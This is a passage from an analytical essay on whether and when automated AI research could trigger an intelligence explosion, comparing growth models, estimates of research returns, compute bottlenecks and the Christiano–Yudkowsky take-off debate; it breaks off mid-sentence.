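where *L* is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth depends on *A* to the power 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero and that power is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential and never reaches infinity. A human workforce that grows exponentially brings exponential growth at best.

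Now let AI do the research, and let *A* stand for how efficiently the AI uses computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, so that

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Automation adds λ to the exponent. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 0.5 with a fixed human workforce, and progress gradually slows in percentage terms. With AI researchers the exponent is 1.3, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date even if computing power stays constant. But if β were 1, the exponent with AI researchers would be 0.8 and there would be no such date. In this model, then, a singularity requires both automated research and a λ greater than β.

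The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. Aghion and colleagues warned that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good people become at everything else. In an earlier version, they found that AI could even slow or end growth if some steps in innovation still need people. AI would make it easier for rivals to take business from an innovator, which would discourage investment in new ideas. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects such "weak links" to slow the acceleration. He points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Simulations by the economist Wim Naudé and colleagues produced an explosion only under very specific and perhaps unlikely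 assumptions.

A wider version of the feedback includes the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI better again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds factories to this loop. If AI and robots could replace nearly all skilled human labour, they could build more factories, robots and AI without waiting for more people. Doubling this industrial base would double output with the same technology, but the larger number of AIs would also improve the technology, so output would more than double.

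Most definitions of general AI cover only intellectual work, so general AI could supply the researchers in Jones's model but not the factory workers. The wider feedback also needs capable robots. If they came years after general AI, the economy would take off later than AI research.

### Could the curve continue without general AI?

In *Technological Singularity* (2018), the AI researcher Alexey Potapov rejects the idea that the singularity depends on general AI. He bases his forecast on Valentin Turchin's theory of "metasystem transitions", in which control systems evolve by developing new levels of control over existing systems. Animals could move before they had senses to control the movement. Simple reflexes then coordinated the responses to those senses, learned associations came to control the reflexes, thought came to control the associations, and culture came to control thought.

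Potapov adds a timeline, drawn mostly from Kurzweil's lists of milestones. Complexity grows exponentially within each level. With each new level, growth speeds up and the next transition comes sooner. Extending the pattern gives another transition within a few decades, after which complexity would double in less than half a year. Potapov expects growth to slow eventually, but only after the new systems have become far more complex than anything today.

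Potapov then separates two claims that people usually treat as one: that the accelerating transitions will continue, and that general AI will probably bring about the next one because it would improve faster than any rival technology. He thinks the forecast depends on the pattern of transitions, not on general AI, so a reader who considers general AI impossible should merely expect some other technology to bring about the next transition.

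Kurzweil's computing trend gives this reasoning some support, because it outlasted each kind of hardware behind it. But Potapov's own account of the alternatives makes it doubtful that anything else could take general AI's place.

Potapov writes that every scenario involves technologies that speed up their own development, and that this usually depends on some form of superintelligence. Genetic engineering might produce smarter people who then improve genetic engineering, but each generation takes years to be born and educated. That is much too slow for complexity to double every six months, a pace that Potapov says implies hardware not limited to biology. Running copies of human brains on computers would be faster, but he expects this to come later than general AI because it requires far more computing power and a detailed understanding of intelligence. Anyone who thinks computers cannot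 support general intelligence would also have to rule out brain copies. This leaves some combination of people, networks and ordinary computers, and Potapov gives no growth rate for it.

Vinge predicted that if machines never "woke up", hardware progress would level off. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and at some point people could no longer manage the complexity without automating the design work. The result would be very powerful hardware, perhaps a golden age, but no further progress. He expected the levelling-off, if it came, in the early 2000s, which was too early. But his reasoning applies to any trend that needs more and more skilled labour to continue.

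Human improvement alone would not keep Potapov's curve going either. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence without AI. Chalmers replied that scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people who would count as geniuses today, but nothing as far beyond a genius as a genius is beyond a mouse. Economic and cultural growth may be more powerful, but he saw little reason to expect it to close such a gap within centuries.

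Potapov is right that general AI is not logically necessary, and that refuting one scenario does not refute all of them. But his forecast of a transition within decades, followed by doublings every six months, requires some technology that can do researchers' work or greatly increase their output. If general AI is the most likely candidate, doubting it should lower confidence in the forecast, unless another candidate becomes more likely by the same amount. The pattern of past transitions can't restore that confidence by itself, since world population also departed from its growth curve after a long record of growth.

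### Many agents instead of one mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google, describe a route to an intelligence explosion that needs no single general AI. They call the idea of one machine bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. AI agents can already copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.

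Evans and his co-authors draw their experimental evidence from reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They report that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, do better on hard problems partly because they simulate a debate between different points of view. Accuracy improved when the researchers encouraged this kind of conversation, and a model rewarded only for correct answers begins to produce more of it.

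This is good evidence that debate helps a model reason, but the experiments did not measure whether groups of agents will make AI research accelerate. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but they give no growth rate or date. The earlier leaps they describe took thousands of years or longer, so "explosion" in their sense need not mean that years of progress happen in months.

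Their route also requires capable AI, because trillions of agents that cannot do research would add nothing to the research workforce. But it matters less whether the AI is a single system. Solomonoff's equations use the total research capacity of a community, so ten thousand machines serve as well as one large one. Good similarly observed in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. A group of specialized agents could therefore start an explosion even if none of them was a general AI, provided that together they could do every step of the research. If none of them can do an essential step, people still have to do it, and their speed limits the research as a whole.

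## Which ability is the trigger, and how sharp the line is

If a group of specialized agents could start an intelligence explosion, general AI is only one of at least four possible triggers, and these could arrive years apart. A forecaster who counts forward from the wrong trigger will get the wrong date, even if the estimate of take-off is good.

| Candidate trigger | What AI can do by then | What may still need people |
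|---|---|---|
| General AI | Match people across the full range of intellectual work | Physical work, such as building chip factories |
| Automated coding | Write and repair the software that AI research uses | Choosing experiments and interpreting the results |
| Automated AI research | Do every step of improving AI | Most work outside AI research |
| Crossover | Contribute more to its own improvement than people do | Up to half the work of improving it |

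General AI is the traditional choice of trigger, but an intelligence explosion wouldn't require all of its abilities. Automated coding is a less demanding candidate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone called the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. But researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and work out what the results mean. So an Automated Coder would start an explosion only if coding were nearly all that held research back.

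Automated AI research is the closest match to the step that Good's argument relies on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluator METR and eight co-authors, calls research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those human researchers could make for the same money. Companies might still employ people for some time after that, because of regulation or slow adoption.

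Crossover comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from other people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives Bostrom's equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Before crossover, most of the effort comes from people, so it grows only as fast as they add staff and money. After crossover, the effort grows with the system's own intelligence.

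The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too small to matter. It would be large enough if Google's products did nearly everything its employees needed, because a 10 percent improvement in all of them would make the employees almost 10 percent more productive.

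The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that a single project could pass crossover and leave everyone else behind. He argues that good software needs thousands of well-made parts, which the rest of the world is improving too, so any feedback that helps the project should help its competitors almost as much. This is a strong objection to the scenario Hanson was arguing against, in which one company takes over the world within weeks. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of when AI progress will speed up, because the whole industry could reach crossover together.

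### AI research before general AI, or after it

AI could take over AI research before it can do most other work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give several reasons: the work is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies know more about their own work than about anyone else's.

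Cunningham and colleagues build the same possibility into their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A machine can often check within hours whether a new algorithm is faster, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a medical treatment worked. AI therefore has fewer chances to learn broad capabilities. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so general AI could arrive twenty years late without delaying an explosion in narrow capabilities.

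Such an explosion might not bring a technological singularity, however. Software and mathematics could advance quickly while messier fields moved slowly, and people could still follow most of what was happening. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but say it could spread, for example if a narrow system discovered algorithms that learn from very few examples.

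The opposite order is also possible. Chalmers defines general AI as having the intelligence of an average human, who cannot do frontier AI research. Even a system as good as the best researchers might cost too much to run. Research also depends on experiments, which take time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or longer, and a company with a million artificial researchers would still have to wait for it or find a way around it.

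### When AI progress can speed up by itself

Because so many abilities could serve as the trigger, it may be better to define the trigger by its effect. Cunningham and colleagues do this in a paper first released in July 2026, which defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it for any feedback at all and others only for a process that needs no humans, as two of them explain in a METR note (2026).

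Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1 percent rise in *A* increases the yearly gain in *A* by more than 1 percent. The effect can come by two routes, so the condition is

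a + (b × c) > 1

The first term, *a*, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. The second term is the indirect effect through AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, with elasticity *c*, and more capable AI finds algorithms faster, with elasticity *b*. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

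To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

- **Returns to research effort.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- **Capability gained from better algorithms.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.
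- **Research effort gained from more capable AI.** They have almost no direct evidence for this number, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to produce that gain.

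The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, and the economists think the survey figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

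That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had added 3 percent each and the last eight 15 percent each, the total would still be just under fourfold, but the most recent models would already be at the threshold. The threshold also depends on uncertain inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, though faster growth in research inputs would raise it again. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It gives a reasonable idea of what to measure, but it can't show how many months or years remain.

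### Why a smooth rise can look like a threshold

If AI does a share *f* of the work of AI research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, a project that used to take 100 days takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days. Research therefore speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*), a limit known as Amdahl's law. The last column of the table shows what happens if AI instead does its share ten times as fast as people.

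| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

The middle column shows how steady automation can look, to anyone watching only the results, as if AI had suddenly crossed a threshold. If the automated share rises from zero by 5 percentage points every year, the speed-up after *t* years is 20/(20 − *t*), the same hyperbolic curve that doubles after 10 years and reaches infinity after 20. Between years 18 and 19, researchers would make as much progress as in the first ten years, about 14 years' worth at the original pace, even though the share would rise by the same 5 points as in every other year.

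The crossover, where half of all progress is due to AI, comes early on this curve, when AI does half the work and research goes twice as fast. That doubling is valuable, but it doesn't reduce years of research to months. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation speeds up research far more than going from zero to 50 percent, so the last few tasks that people do matter more for the date than the first half of the work.

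The formula doesn't account for AI having better ideas than people, which could speed up research even more. It also leaves out the possibility that discoveries become harder to make, in which case doing research ten times as fast would bring less than ten times the progress. Waiting for chips belongs in the share that AI has not taken over, but a survey of how employees spend their time would probably miss it. Finally, the formula takes *f* as given, although faster research should produce better AI, which would raise *f* sooner and make the curve steeper.

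Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which the acceleration stops. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency only doubles. They call the result a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. A forecaster who saw the start of one could easily mistake it for an explosion.

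### The case for a gradual take-off

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Christiano (2018) argued that there would be no sharp line. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. The world will therefore already be changing very quickly when the better AI arrives.

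Under a test Christiano proposed, take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading here, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now. Bostrom reserved "slow" for a take-off lasting decades or centuries, and would call one that lasted a few years "moderate".

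Past growth mostly fits the gradual pattern. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but the group found no later exceptions.

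In his response to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky (2021) accepted that there will always be an earlier, slightly worse system, but denied that it will have almost the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, yet they have far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world.

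Christiano replied to the last example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers optimize AI for usefulness at every stage, so they should get useful systems along the way. Yudkowsky answered that evolution still found a small change to an ape's brain that brought competence in many new fields at once, so such changes must exist and AI developers could come across one. This shows that a jump is possible, but not that one is likely when thousands of people are looking for every smaller gain first.

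The nuclear pile is the better argument, because it explains how a gradual cause can have a sharp effect. A chain reaction grows if each fission causes slightly more than one other, and dies out if it causes slightly fewer. Similarly, in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, growth speeds up if the total elasticity is above 1 and slows down if it is below. But near 1, the difference takes time to show. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when people stop adding researchers and chips. With a total elasticity of 1.1, the growth rate is only 12 percent higher a year later, although the equation reaches infinity in about nine years. With 0.9, the growth rate is 10 percent lower after a year and has halved after nine. People might therefore need years of good data to notice that they had crossed the line.

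Yudkowsky also disputed the use of world output as a measure. He expected it to keep growing at its usual pace until AI was powerful enough to bypass regulators and other institutions, and then to break from the trend all at once. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. So even if AI research sped up gradually, the economy could still fail Christiano's test. Christiano favoured the gradual view but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

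In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson quantified the gradual view in an early formal model of take-off based on computing power. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The model has no sudden jump, but the blog compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. For dating a singularity, a rise this fast works almost like a trigger, because counting from its start rather than its end changes the date by only about three years.

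### Altman's claim that take-off has begun

Altman presented the smoothest version of the gradual view in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He said people were already using AI to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected wonders to become routine one after another, and described the process as "one smooth curve". AI Magazine (2025) quoted him as saying that whether someone declared general AI in 2026 or 2028 mattered far less than the smooth exponential.

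Altman was right that feedback had begun, but feedback alone is a very low standard, since better computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter standard, and Cunningham and colleagues found that AI still did not meet it a year after Altman's essay. Klainerman also disputes Altman's claim, arguing that people still direct the process.

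Altman's two images also conflict. An event horizon is a point of no return, but a smooth exponential has no such point, so no date on the curve would mark the start of take-off. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that, on Altman's account, every new ability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Because any progress would confirm that claim, it is of little help in dating the transformation.

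### How often technology jumps

Around the time of Christiano's essay, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* asked whether general AI would bring a sudden jump. It defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of the jump is the number of years it would have taken to make the same gain at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, computer chess jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress.

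Jumps of more than ten years are rare. The group had verified about five across all of technology, nuclear weapons among them, and it excluded trivial cases in which a new invention takes some count from zero to one. It then reviewed eleven arguments that general AI would be an exception. The main ones were these:

| Argument for a jump at general AI | Reply from AI Impacts |
|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than other apes with similar brains | Evolution was not selecting for what humans do well, and much of their success may come from sharing knowledge |
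| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and few caused a jump |
| Developers can make many copies of a finished system | They could also copy the slightly worse system it replaces |
| AI that matches people at everything will far exceed them at some things | People can use machines for those things earlier |
| A small technical gain can have a large payoff, as when a boat can first reach the next island | Developers will spend more to get there, which offsets much of the gain |
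| Overtaking humans is a threshold in itself | People vary in skill, and machines overtake them at different times in different tasks |
| AI will improve AI | Feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate |

None of the arguments convinced AI Impacts, though it called the question open. Its reply about copying is the one most worth disputing. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. AI Impacts would answer that the company could already run millions of slightly worse AI researchers by then, so the workforce would not really jump. But if the slightly worse ones cannot do some essential step, people have to do it for all of them, and millions of copies bring little extra speed. Automating that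 last step could then release most of the gain at once. Copying therefore makes a jump larger only if the final tasks stay hard to automate until late and are then automated quickly.

One can also doubt a discontinuity without doubting an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts pointed out that a feedback loop in which each step is only a little faster than the last would not strictly be a discontinuity. It said that quantitative models showing very fast growth would strengthen the case. Such models now exist, and some predict rapid acceleration after full automation, but only for certain values of parameters that nobody has measured well.

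### Is human level special, and is general AI a milestone?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) accepted that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point, but saw no reason why it should be ours. Human intelligence varies from person to person, so it is a region rather than a single point on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to humans. Copernicus and Darwin had already shown that humans are less special than they liked to think. One could answer that humans are the first creatures able to design new intelligence, but Walsh called this circular because it assumes that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start a singularity.

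Human level matters instead because humans currently do the research. Once AI can do the same work at the same cost, a company can add researchers by buying chips. This answer also avoids the circularity, because it doesn't assume that people will build such a machine and only describes what changes if they do. Much of Walsh's point still holds, however, because the relevant level is that of an AI researcher, task by task and at a particular price. Nothing in particular happens when AI matches the average person.

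Walsh thought his stronger objection was that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning. That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it does not apply to systems whose task is AI research, and AI has since improved some of the algorithms used to train it. Whether those improvements lead to enough further improvements depends on how strong the feedback is.

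In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that a company's announcement of general AI would have no practical consequences. They contrasted it with the first atomic bomb, which was unmistakable and had immediate effects. People disagree about whether general AI already exists. Some commentators had applied the term to OpenAI's o3 model, released that year, while others saw a modest improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity and computers, because businesses have to develop products, train employees and reorganize their work.

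Much of this is persuasive about the wider economy, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside an AI company, which can put a better research system to work in its own laboratories almost immediately, without persuading hospitals or banks to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI research to meet its own limits, such as the cost of computing, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas. But they admit they could be wrong, and recommend early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They think recursive self-improvement could arrive well before general AI or long after it, so definitions of general AI are a poor guide to its timing. Someone who believes in a trigger can accept all of this and watch for automated AI research instead of general AI.

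## Whether crossing the line is enough

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow if AI became able to do all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them, or research might run short of something AI can't supply.

### The equation for automated research

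To weigh rising difficulty against a growing workforce, Chan and colleagues use the version of Jones's growth model in which AI does all the research. Research labour, *E*, is then proportional to software quality, *A*, which usually means algorithmic efficiency. The percentage growth rate of software quality is

(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β how much harder each advance makes the next one. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage gain that the same researchers can achieve in a year.

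Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It counts how many times software quality doubles in the long run when research labour doubles once. After full automation, better software is also what supplies more labour. If r is above 1, each doubling of labour therefore pays for more than the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, it pays for less, and the percentage growth rate fades. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. (Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but the dividing line is 1 for both quantities.)

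The link between *E* and *A* is easiest to defend when better software makes AI cheaper to run. When it makes AI more capable instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they admit is questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, more capable AI could speed up research by much more than the equation allows.

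### Ten times faster after 17 months

Chan and colleagues worked through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double training efficiency.

| Doublings of software quality | Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start |
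|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Infinite | 19.0 | no limit |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. The equation reaches infinity less than two months later, so it has to stop applying before then.

The exponents are averages from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and each is hard to believe on its own. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill concede that values above 1 are unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the two exponents, r, is still about right. But the timing depends on the difference between the exponents, not their ratio, so a good estimate of r would show whether progress accelerates but not how soon. If both exponents were half as large, r would stay the same,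 but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers and compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast the software in each field had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

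The table gives their other two results, along with a figure for computer vision from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), relies mainly on how much less computing power language models now need to answer questions equally well.

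| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but all except one of the ranges extend below it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, put r between 1 and 4 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That conclusion fits most of the central estimates, but it is far from certain.

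All these figures may also be too high, because they come from years in which companies' computing power grew very quickly. Some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves large models but does little for small ones. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. That factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9 percent a year, which would put r near 0.1. This estimate is too low, since companies would keep the large computers they already have and could still find improvements that work on them. But if computing power stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest.

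Other errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Some also count only the labour and chips of leading AI companies, which use ideas from universities. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would reduce the measured growth in research effort and raise r. Nobody knows how much these errors cancel out.

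### Chips for experiments

The equation treats labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added computing power for experiments to the equation. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

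| How well labour can replace experiments | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ greater than β, so r above 1 |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | λ times labour's share of research greater than β |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

If the condition in the last row held, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, so they do not expect a software-only explosion if labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

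The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending, and labour for the other third. On that assumption, they would have to divide all their estimates of r by three, which would put every one below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies used much more computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages, which gave a σ of 2.58 and made an explosion look possible. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need test runs nearly as large as their company's biggest models. Those models had grown so much that each run cost more, even though computing power had become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the result is statistically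 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour cannot replace large experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used one unit of computing power on research for every three on training. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that, of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, 90 percent went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the results, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

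Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might learn to do this better. Better software would also let the same chips run more experiments. But this gain may not help if the experiments have to imitate the largest training runs, because better algorithms make the experiments and those runs equally more efficient.

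A shortage of chips could also limit the pace of progress without preventing a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, considers a formula in which labour is a fairly poor replacement for experiments. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This rules out infinite growth, but a decade of progress would take four months at that speed. The pace would fall as ideas became harder to find, but years' worth of advances could come first.

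### Tasks that still need people

Amdahl's law, in its usual form, treats the share of work that people do as fixed. Tadepalli lets that share shrink as AI improves, and finds that an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. If AI only takes over more tasks, the same chips have to do more kinds of work, and total research labour stops growing.

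Tadepalli measures how fast AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. If AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's test, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

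The two kinds of progress have separate returns, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover conflicting published estimates. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, which is more informative than the 49 percent figure. The human share of research seems to be shrinking fast enough, so the more likely obstacle to an explosion is that AI doesn't become cheaper to run quickly enough.

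This result also means that an explosion could begin before AI did every task. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but growth can still reach infinity if the share they keep shrinks quickly enough. However, the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so even a simulation that ends in an explosion shows only that research labour would not be the obstacle.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extended the feedback loop to include several fields whose advances help one another, such as software and chip design, and the output that pays for research. According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. In the World Commerce Review column *Supercharging AI into explosive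 growth*, the economic condition is that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

These wider loops make an explosion more likely but take longer. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration, 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and 80 percent for producing more chips alone, which is the slowest of the three. These figures are judgements rather than measurements.

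### How many researchers can work at once

The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) shows that this can't be right, because it would mean a factory could double its productivity in ten minutes if it hired enough engineers. In reality, the engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

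At any given time, then, there is a ceiling on how much research labour a project can use. Better tools can raise it. A good simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a research project use more of them. The result depends on how fast such tools improve. If r is above 1, there are three possibilities:
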